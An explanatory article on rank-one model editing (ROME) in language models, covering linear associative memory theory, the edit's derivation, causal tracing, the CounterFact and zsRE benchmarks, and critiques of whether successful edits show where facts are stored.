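# Rank-one model editing as evidence that MLP layers store facts as linear associative memories

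## How an MLP layer can be read as a memory

Rank-one model editing changes one fact in a language model without retraining it. The editor adds a correction, the product of one column vector and one row vector, to a single weight matrix in an MLP layer. For example, an edit can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ideally without changing its other answers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique for language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly as an experiment in how such models work. They derived the correction by treating the matrix as a simple kind of memory, and they took the success of the edits as evidence that models store facts that way. Other researchers dispute the inference, or accept it but hold that the memory is overcrowded, or argue that new facts belong in a separate store.

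### From a prompt to the next word

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in Meng and colleagues' main experiments, has 48 of them. A block does not replace the vector at a token position. It adds to it, so each position carries a running state h that grows by two contributions per block:

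h (after the block) = h (before the block) + a + m

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer, which processes each position separately. After the last block, the model converts the running state at the final token into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and "Seattle" should have the highest probability.

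Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the MLP layers processing the token "Needle" have no access to the words "is in the city of" that follow it. Anything those layers contribute about the Space Needle has to reach the end of the prompt through attention.

The MLP layer itself expands its input, applies a nonlinearity and projects the result back down. In the older form, with x for the normalised running state,

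k = σ(W_in x), m = Wk

where σ is a function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The vector k is typically four times as long as x. Most current models use a gated version, which Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, write as

k = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), m = Wk

with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. The two forms differ only in how they produce k. Both finish with a plain matrix multiplication, and the matrix W in that step, the down-projection, is the one that rank-one editing changes.

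Leading open models such as GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.6 replace the single MLP layer with a pool of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that activates a few of them for each token. As Maksimov and colleagues point out, one layer then contains many down-projections rather than one, and its output is a weighted sum of the active experts' outputs. Nearly all closed-form editing research has used models with undivided MLP layers.

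### A matrix as a memory

A linear associative memory is a matrix W for which Wk ≈ v holds across many pairs of a key vector k and a value vector v. Model-editing researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Treating an MLP weight matrix W as a memory for facts means assuming that its input k identifies the subject, and that its output v carries information about the subject that later blocks can turn into "Seattle".

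The idea is fifty years older than its use on language models. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at the same construction, Kohonen as an engineering model and Anderson as a model of groups of neurons whose connections change in proportion to the product of the activity at their two ends. Each pair contributes one outer product, the matrix that results from multiplying a column vector by a row vector, and the memory is their sum:

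W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Presenting the key k₁, scaled to length one, gives

Wk₁ = v₁ + v₂(k₂·k₁) + v₃(k₃·k₁) + …

If the keys are all at right angles to one another, every dot product after the first term is zero and recall is perfect. Otherwise, parts of other values leak into the answer. Kohonen called this crosstalk, and Anderson described recall as the stored pattern plus a calculable amount of noise. The same leakage is also useful because a damaged or partial key still retrieves roughly the right value. Kohonen demonstrated this by storing patterns from a 140-element grid in 4,000 randomly wired memory elements and recovering them from fragments.

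A better matrix exists for keys that overlap. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values as the columns of V. The least-squares memory is the W that makes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible, and its solution is

W = VK⁺

where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, credit this version to Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*. When the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others, K⁺K is the identity matrix. Then WK = VK⁺K = V, and recall is exact even though the keys overlap.

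A two-dimensional example shows the limit of exact recall. Take k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). For k₁, the sum of outer products returns v₁ + 0.6v₂, while the least-squares matrix returns exactly v₁. Now add a third key, k₃ = (0, 1). Because k₂ equals 0.6k₁ + 0.8k₃, any matrix that returns v₁ and v₃ correctly must return 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₃ for k₂, regardless of the intended v₂. Unless v₂ happens to have that value, no matrix can recall all three pairs exactly, and the best one can only spread the error across them. In general, at most N keys with N entries can be linearly independent, so an MLP layer with 4,096 entries in k can exactly recall arbitrary values for at most 4,096 pairs. This is not a strict limit on useful memories, because a language model only needs to score the right token above the others, which does not require a perfect v.

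### Single neurons as slots

According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's inventors had themselves remarked that the MLP layer could be interpreted as a key-value memory, but Geva, Schuster and colleagues provided the detailed evidence in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). They started with individual neurons, treating each one in the layer's expanded middle as a memory slot. The neuron's incoming weights are the slot's key, which detects some pattern in the text. Its outgoing weights, one column of W, are the slot's value, which the researchers converted into a ranking of possible next words.

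They studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, one neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes" and another to text about television shows. The results for the values were weaker. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's value ranked highest matched the word that followed the neuron's most strongly activating fragment up to 3.5% of the time. This was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still rare, and in the lower layers the match rate was close to zero.

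Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 slots, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every slot in it. If the layer's output is usually a blend that no single slot predicts, a single slot is unlikely to store a whole fact. Slots may well still hold readable patterns. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they are almost as readable as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to extract readable features.

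### The matrix as a whole

Bau and colleagues instead used Kohonen's matrix to edit an image generator. Their key was the set of features at one location in an image, and their value was the patch of output features that one layer produces there. They found that overwriting a single association, while keeping the squared error on all the others as small as possible, changes the matrix by a rank-one term. In a generator of church pictures, such an edit turned domes into pointed spires and changed 92% of dome pixels correctly, as measured by a separate image-labelling network. Retraining all the generator's weights on the same goal changed 41% correctly. Replacing domes with trees was harder, with 49% correct for the edit and 10% for retraining. Another edit removed the stock-photo watermarks that the generator had learned from its training images. In 1,000 pictures, the unmodified model produced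 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom, and the edited model produced none.

Meng and colleagues applied this reading to the down-projection of a language model. It describes the same multiplication as the per-neuron reading but divides it up differently, and it changes what "key" means. Geva and colleagues use the word for a fixed set of weights belonging to one neuron, whereas Meng and colleagues use it for the whole vector k, which the model computes for each input. A fact is then a pairing of one such vector with one output, so it uses many columns of W and shares each of them with many other facts.

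The readings imply different ways to edit a fact. If facts are stored in slots, an editor should find the few neurons responsible and change their columns. Meng and colleagues tried an existing method of that type, Knowledge Neurons, on GPT-2 XL with deliberately false target facts. After editing, the false object was more probable than the true one in 28.7% of cases, up from 22.2% before. This failure does not refute the per-neuron reading, because the method may have picked the wrong neurons.

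### How researchers score an edit

Researchers judge an edit on efficacy (success on the prompt that defined the edit), generalisation (success on paraphrases of that prompt) and specificity (no change in other facts). Most of the test prompts come from two datasets, and both were still in use in June 2026, when *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) described them as its benchmarks.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each containing a false fact to write into the model. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and a paraphrase is "Gazi University is headquartered in". To test specificity, the record lists ten prompts about other organisations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society, whose locations should not change. Meng and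 colleagues chose these organisations because their keys are likely to resemble the edited key, which makes them prone to bleed-over, a change to a fact that nobody meant to edit.

The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), began as a question-answering collection, and the target answers in its records are true. One record sets the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service to 1958. The edit question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", and a clumsy machine-generated paraphrase tests generalisation. An unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, tests specificity.

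"Efficacy" means different things on CounterFact and zsRE. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. On zsRE, the new object must be the model's top prediction. Suppose an edit replaces Ankara with Glasgow, and the edited model then gives Glasgow a probability of 2%, Ankara 1% and Istanbul 40%. The edit passes by CounterFact's rule and fails by zsRE's. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 22.2% on both, but on zsRE this means that it already gives the right answer about a fifth of the time, and on CounterFact that it rates the false object above the true one about as often. Newer work still uses both kinds of measure. *AlphaEdit* (2024) defines its zsRE scores by top prediction, and *EvoEdit* (2025) reports "efficacy success" for one dataset and top-prediction accuracy for the other. Scores from different papers, or even from two columns of one paper,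 may not be comparable.

Even the stricter rule overstates how well editing works. Benchmarks commonly use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer when checking each later one, so an early mistake can't affect the rest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rescored single edits by letting the model write freely and having another model judge the answer. For rank-one edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, success fell from 99.6% to 83.6% on CounterFact, from 96.4% to 74.1% on zsRE, and from 95.5% to 58.5% on their own set of ordinary questions. Most of these edits still worked, but the near-perfect results were partly due to the scoring method.

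Specificity scores deserve even more suspicion. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 zsRE specificity questions, and only about 33% of its answers matched the dataset's. On the other 67%, the model still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right under teacher forcing, because a phrase such as "Institute of Technology" is easy to finish once "Massachusetts" is supplied. Such a test can barely detect the loss of a fact. Consistent with this, every editor in Meng and colleagues' zsRE comparison scored within about a point of the unedited model. CounterFact's test on neighbouring subjects is more sensitive, but Liu and colleagues object that it detects only a drift towards the one new object, so the score could stay perfect if an edit made the model place the Turkish Historical Society in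 Istanbul instead of Glasgow.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that MLP layers store facts as linear memories bundles together claims about writing, about training and about location.

The claim about writing is that an editor can use W as a memory. Algebraically, this is almost trivial, because for any matrix and any nonzero key, some rank-one change makes the matrix return any chosen value. The empirical question is whether later blocks turn the new value into the new answer (efficacy), whether they still do so when the prompt is paraphrased (generalisation), and whether neighbouring facts stay unchanged (specificity).

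The claim about training is that W already held facts in this form before anyone edited it. Meng and colleagues build this into their derivation by assuming that the trained W is the least-squares solution for some earlier set of keys K and values V. Any W satisfies this assumption, with zero error, if V is whatever W currently returns for the keys in K. The edit formula then installs the new value while disturbing present outputs as little as possible, which is sensible whether or not those outputs encode facts. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) review a theorem that any linear layer trained by gradient descent equals its starting weights plus a sum of outer products, one per training input. The "values" in that sum are error signals, not facts, so the theorem doesn't show that W stores facts. It also covers every linear layer in the network, so it gives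 no reason to single out the down-projection as the place where knowledge is stored. A layer can at least satisfy the stronger claim. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a transformer in which one matrix holds next-token statistics as outer products of nearly orthogonal vectors, though the matrix was constructed to do so.

The localisation claim is that a particular fact is stored in a particular layer. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts while processing the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of those middle layers could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the layer they edited, shows that layer 18 can hold the new fact, but not where the old fact was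 stored. The edit might have worked equally well if the old fact had been in layer 15 or spread across ten layers.

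## The case that rank-one edits reveal how facts are stored

Meng and colleagues argued in two steps that fact storage is localised. First they interfered with a model's activations while it completed factual prompts, to find which internal states the answer depended on. Then they edited the weights there, to see whether the model would behave as though only one fact had changed.

### Causal tracing

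The first step, causal tracing, compares three runs of the same prompt. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens as these enter the model, which makes "Seattle" much less probable. In the restored run, they add the noise again but restore the saved state at one token and one layer, then let the model compute everything after it as usual. If this makes "Seattle" probable again, the restored state must have carried information about the subject that the answer depends on.

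Meng and colleagues ran this procedure on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. On average, the probability of the correct answer fell from 27.0% in the clean run to about 8.5% in the corrupted one. They report this difference, called the average total effect, as 18.6 percentage points. The indirect effect of a state is the part of this loss that is recovered by restoring that state.

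Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers recovered a lot, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. There was also a second site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring one running state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. The model has no access to the words "is in downtown" at that token, so the state can only hold information about the Space Needle and cannot be an answer to the question.

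A running state is the sum of everything earlier layers have added, so this result does not show which component supplied the information. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where restoring it around layer 32 raised the probability of the correct answer to 16.5%.

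These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring the MLP or attention output of a single layer generally had a negligible effect. The MLP peak is for the window centred on layer 17. Tracing therefore points to a band of middle layers, but gives no reason to think that any one of them holds a whole fact.

To separate the input of this process from its output, Meng and colleagues again restored a running state at the subject token, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values so that the restored state could not influence them. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. A natural reading is that an early state mainly identifies the subject, and the middle MLP layers turn that identity into useful information, which a later state already contains. Freezing attention in the same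 way produced no such difference between low and high layers.

The pattern held under several kinds of noise and also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). But it is an average, and individual facts depart from it. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers also had a more visible effect at the subject token. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that attention weights may store more of the factual information in those models.

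Restoring a state shows that the state is enough to recover part of the answer, but not that the model needs it. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, describe a complementary experiment in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the outputs of components to zero. Zeroing the MLP outputs across ten layers removed about 88% of the related attributes that the researchers could read from the subject's representation. Zeroing the attention outputs removed less than 30%.

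### The localised factual association hypothesis

These results led Meng and colleagues to hypothesize that middle MLP layers recall facts at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They supposed that each of these layers adds stored properties of the subject to the running state, so that the properties accumulate from layer to layer.

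If recall depends on ten layers together, changing one of them might have little effect. A test that edits a single matrix therefore also relies on their conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. They based this on earlier research that found that swapping the order of transformer layers changes a model's behaviour only slightly. If the conjecture is right, a strong enough new value in one layer can outweigh what the others add.

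### Deriving the edit

The editor wants a new matrix Ŵ that returns the new value v∗ for the subject's key k∗ and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old memory:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗

As before, K and V hold the old keys and values, and the trained W by assumption already solves this problem without the constraint. Setting the derivative of ‖WK − V‖² to zero shows what that means:

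WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

For the constrained problem, Meng and colleagues use the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, which introduces an unknown vector Λ to enforce the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero now gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. Writing C for KKᵀ leaves

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of C, which is symmetric, gives the edit:

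Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

The added term has rank one. The constraint Ŵk∗ = v∗ then determines Λ:

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The numerator is the residual, the difference between the target value and the value W currently returns for k∗. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the edited matrix returns exactly the target value for k∗. Meng and colleagues named the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing.

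Because V has dropped out, the editor doesn't need the old values. The only information about the old memory in the formula is C, the uncentred covariance of the keys (the mean is not subtracted). Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors, collected at all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles, not only names. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the edit, so an average over a sample works as well as a sum over all keys.

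The formula also gives the side effect on any other key k:

(Ŵ − W)k = p(v∗ − Wk∗), where p = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The number p is the whitened overlap between the two keys, which is the fraction of the edit's change that applies to k. For the edited key, p is 1. For a key with p = 0.1, the output moves by a tenth of the residual, in the same direction.

Kowshik and Feucht describe C⁻¹k∗ as the "unskewed" direction of the key. The skew is considerable in GPT-2 XL, where keys have 6,400 entries but 629 directions account for half of their total squared length (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*). Two unrelated keys can overlap a good deal merely because both have large components along these directions. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks those components, so the edit relies more on directions along which keys from ordinary text usually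 have small components.

Adding up the squared changes over all the keys in K gives the total disturbance to the memory:

‖(Ŵ − W)K‖² = ‖v∗ − Wk∗‖² / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

When a subject's key lies along rarely used directions, the denominator is large, and a small change to the weights is enough to change the subject's facts. Liu and colleagues call this denominator, apart from scaling constants, the "editability" of a fact.

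### The correction in two dimensions

Suppose a memory holds two facts with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and each value is a single number, so W is one row of two entries. We want to raise the first value by 2 without changing the second.

The simplest write adds the outer product 2k₁ᵀ, which is the row (2, 0). The output for k₁ rises by 2, as intended. But the output for k₂ also rises, by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, because the keys overlap.

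For the corrected write, the two keys give

C = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] and C⁻¹ = [1, −0.75; −0.75, 2.125]

with a semicolon between rows. Then C⁻¹k₁ = (1, −0.75). Its dot product with k₁ is 1, so Λ = 2, and the edit adds the row (2, −1.5). The output for k₁ still rises by 2. The output for k₂ changes by 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.

This protection is perfect only because the memory has as many dimensions as keys. With a third stored key k₃ = (0, 1), the same calculation adds roughly the row (2, −0.59), which raises the output for k₂ by 0.73 and lowers the output for k₃ by 0.59. The sum of the squared errors on the two old facts is 0.88, compared with 1.44 for the simple write, so the correction still helps, but it shifts some of the error to a fact that the simple write would have left unchanged. The same happens in a language model, because ordinary text produces far more distinct keys than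 a key has dimensions. The edit minimizes the total disturbance but doesn't guarantee that any particular fact is preserved.

### Choosing the key and the value

The key k∗ should represent the subject in any context, but the vector k at the subject's last token depends partly on the words before it. Meng and colleagues therefore had the model generate short random texts, placed each in front of the subject's name, and averaged the resulting keys. They report using 50 prefixes in the main text but 20 in the implementation notes (ten of five tokens and ten of ten tokens). Leaving the prefixes out lowered the overall score on CounterFact (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity) from 89.2 to 86.1, and longer prefixes made almost no difference.

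The words after the subject cannot affect k, so an edit produces the same new value for "Gazi University is headquartered in" and "Gazi University is based in".

The value v∗ is harder to choose, because no one knows beforehand which vector encodes "located in Paris" for the later layers. Meng and colleagues searched for it by gradient descent. They left all weights unchanged, replaced the MLP output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z, ran the rest of the network, and adjusted z for up to 20 steps to make the new object more probable. They again used the random prefixes so that z would work in varied contexts.

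With this goal alone, the search might find a vector that produces "Paris" by making the model treat the Space Needle as something else, such as a French person. So a second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues the prompt "Space Needle is a", measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions with and without z. The best z becomes v∗, and the formula writes it into W. The edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one graphics card.

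Only the last of these operations depends on the theory of linear memory. The search for v∗ uses all the nonlinear layers above the edited one and continues until the new object is probable or the steps run out. Success on the prompt that defined the edit is therefore nearly guaranteed and provides little evidence about how facts are stored. Scores on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects are more informative because the search did not use them.

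### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, one at a time, starting from the original weights each time. They compared their method with fine-tuning a single MLP layer, with and without a cap on the change to each weight, and with MEND and KE, which train an auxiliary network to predict good weight changes. They also trained MEND and KE on CounterFact. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

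| Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Rank-one edit | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| KE, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 |

Every method in the table could make the model repeat the new statement. Fine-tuning also changed most answers to paraphrases, but it spoiled more than a third of the previously correct answers about neighbouring subjects. Constrained fine-tuning preserved most of those answers but failed on half the paraphrases. Only the rank-one edit did well on both paraphrases and neighbouring subjects.

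The probabilities suggest that CounterFact's lenient scoring rule did not make a weak edit look strong. On paraphrases, the new object was more probable than the old one by an average of 62.7 percentage points after a rank-one edit, compared with 46.6 after fine-tuning. On neighbouring subjects, the true object's average lead fell only from 5.0 points to 4.2 after a rank-one edit.

Results were similar for GPT-J on 2,000 facts. The rank-one edit scored 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbours, compared with 96.6% and 10.3% for fine-tuning. The unedited model scored 83.0% on neighbours. On zsRE, the rank-one edit succeeded on 99.8% of edit questions but did worse on paraphrases than versions of MEND and KE trained on zsRE.

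Text the model generates freely gives a better sense of what an edit does. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model put Loch Lomond nearby. The edits didn't mention vaccines or Loch Lomond, so the new value must have connected with other things the model had learned.

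For 50 edits, fifteen volunteers compared text generated after rank-one editing with text generated after constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to choose the rank-one text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. Some edits also changed what kind of thing the model described the subject as, despite the penalty against this. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

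### Why the authors read this as confirmation

To score well on both paraphrases and neighbours, an edit has to apply to one subject, however the question is phrased, and to hardly anything else. Either score alone is easy to get. An editor that makes the model answer "Glasgow" to every question about headquarters will do well on paraphrases, and MEND trained on CounterFact came close to doing this. Scoring well on neighbours only requires an edit that affects one exact sentence.

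The hypothesis explains how a single write can do this. If the key identifies the subject, the layer will output the new value whenever the subject appears and seldom otherwise. If the value represents a property in the form that later layers normally read, they can use it to answer differently worded questions. Unlike MEND and KE, the method had no examples of successful edits to learn from. Apart from the search for v∗, its advantage came from an idea about where to write the fact and in what form.

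The best location for the edit also agreed with causal tracing. When Meng and colleagues tried the edit at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, it worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, next to the centre of the MLP effect in causal tracing. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly, damaged other facts, or both. Tracing changes activations and editing changes weights, so their agreement was more persuasive than either result alone.

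They also fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, near the late site where tracing had found attention to be important, until the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model repeated this claim, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it called the tower a symbol of France. After the equivalent rank-one edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome and put it across from St. Peter's Basilica. This is what we would expect if middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject and late attention only helps to select the next word.

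The comparison with fine-tuning is less conclusive because the rank-one edit differs from ordinary fine-tuning in several ways, including the covariance correction, the random prefixes and the penalty on changing the subject. Its higher scores therefore cannot all count as evidence for linear storage. The prefixes account for only about three points of the overall score, but the table has no such estimate for the other differences.

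The best layer also depends on the editing method. Fine-tuning the same type of matrix in GPT-2 XL worked best at layer 1, far below the layers identified by tracing. A peak at layer 18 may therefore partly reflect where rank-one edits are easiest to make.

### The limits they stated

The method changes one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues left large batches of edits to a follow-up paper.

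The edits also work in only one direction. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, answers to prompts about the Space Needle change, but a prompt asking for Seattle's iconic landmark may still produce "Space Needle". This fits the hypothesis of a memory with keys, because Seattle has a different key and the edit did not change the value stored for it. Changing both answers takes two edits, so "fact" here means something narrower than what a person learns on hearing that a building has moved.

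"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" studied only associations between a subject and an object, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. It also warned that a model with a successfully edited fact will still invent other plausible but false claims.

### Newer models

These results are from 2022, and the models are now old. Researchers have since run rank-one editing on several newer open models, and single edits still succeed on their own prompts. Liu and colleagues, who also measured the spread of GPT-2 XL's keys, made 10,000 independent edits in each of three models, restoring the original weights after each one. They counted an edit as successful only if the new object became the model's top answer, and 99.7% succeeded in GPT-2 XL and 99.9% in both GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. *ALOE* (2026) includes the method as a baseline on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B,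 but tests it on long series of successive edits, which is much harder.

Rank-one edits succeed less often on paraphrases under stricter scoring. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports that rank-one edits from CounterFact succeeded on 98.8% of edit prompts in Qwen3-1.7B but on only 39.4% of paraphrases. GPT-2 XL scored 99.4% on edit prompts and 46.7% on paraphrases, far below the 96.4% on paraphrases that Meng and colleagues had reported for it. The scoring rule explains part of the gap, since the unedited GPT-2 XL scores 0% on the edit prompts here but 22.2% under the original rule. Differences in implementation or in the choice of paraphrases probably contributed as well, given the average lead of 62.7 points in the original experiment.

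The best layer to edit varies from model to model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) tested a corrected version of the method, which uses the averaged key consistently throughout the formula, at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma3-12B. With the best single layer for each model, 98.7% to 100% of CounterFact edits succeeded on their own prompts. These layers were much the same across datasets but sat in different parts of the network in different models, and causal tracing often failed to pick them. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) searched for the best layer of Llama-3 and chose layer 1, far from the middle of the network, for its batch edits.

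The evidence for the conjecture that layers are interchangeable is stronger in some models than in others. In Llama-2-7B, Datta and colleagues found that edits at randomly chosen layers scored 81.2% on zsRE paraphrases, compared with 89.9% at layers selected with a gradient-based method. The gap was larger in GPT-2 XL, for which Meng and colleagues proposed the idea, with scores of 59.2% and 81.5%. However, random choice includes layers outside the middle, so these results do not directly test Meng and colleagues' claim.

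Causal tracing has given mixed results on newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters. In the GPT family and most Llama models, early MLP layers at the last subject token had a large effect, as the hypothesis predicts. In Qwen2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect, often stronger than that of the MLP layers.

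Freezing components gave a different result. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, freezing the MLP layer with the most concentrated effect removed 83.6% of what restoration had recovered, while freezing the corresponding attention layer removed only 8.3%. Choe and colleagues discount the attention result because information can take other routes around a frozen attention layer. When they instead set attention outputs to zero across five layers at a time, the information about the subject dropped sharply. Their conclusion that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers depends on preferring this second test to freezing, but both tests are compatible with attention and MLP layers each contributing. They suggest that editing methods should concentrate on attention in such models. Yet the rank-one edits to Qwen3-1.7B, a later model of the same family, changed only an MLP matrix and almost always succeeded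 on the prompts used to make them.

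## The case that successful edits say little about where facts are stored

The success of those Qwen3 edits is less surprising than it seems, because a rank-one edit can succeed at a site that never stored the fact.

### Control and storage

Take any matrix W, any nonzero key k and any target value v. For every vector u with uᵀk ≠ 0, the matrix

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

returns exactly v when it receives k. Meng and colleagues' edit is the case u = C⁻¹k. The formula works equally well on a matrix of random numbers that stores nothing, and the search for v∗ makes the new answer close to guaranteed. Success on the edit prompt therefore shows that this site can control the answer. It leaves open where the model kept the old fact.

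Suppose a model's preference for Seattle over Paris as the location of the Space Needle is the sum of its layers' contributions, and only layer 10 contributes, adding +4. An edit that makes layer 18 contribute −6 brings the total to −2, and the model answers Paris. Layer 18 held nothing about the Space Needle before the edit, and layer 10 still contributes +4. Nobody could tell from the answer alone whether the edit had replaced the original fact or outweighed it.

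Meng and colleagues' results on paraphrases, neighbouring subjects and different tokens are more informative. They are good evidence that the keys distinguish one subject from another and that later layers read a subject's properties from the last token of its name. But this evidence concerns the vectors that enter W and the layers that read its output. Editing a matrix between them could change the answer even if that matrix contributed nothing to the old one.

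### Does tracing predict where edits work?

Meng and colleagues had shown only that, on average, the layers with the strongest tracing effects are also the best layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and the fact has to be edited there, then a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit at layer 6.

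They tested 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP outputs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and made separate rank-one edits at nine layers from the first to the last. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new object, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from layer 6, where this model is usually edited.

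The average edit score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure calls for some caution because eight of the nine layers score near the maximum, so most of the variance must come from the contrast with the last layer. A rank-one edit can hardly succeed there, since it changes the MLP output at the subject's last token and no later attention layer can carry the change to the end of the prompt. Scores near the maximum also vary little, which leaves little for tracing to predict.

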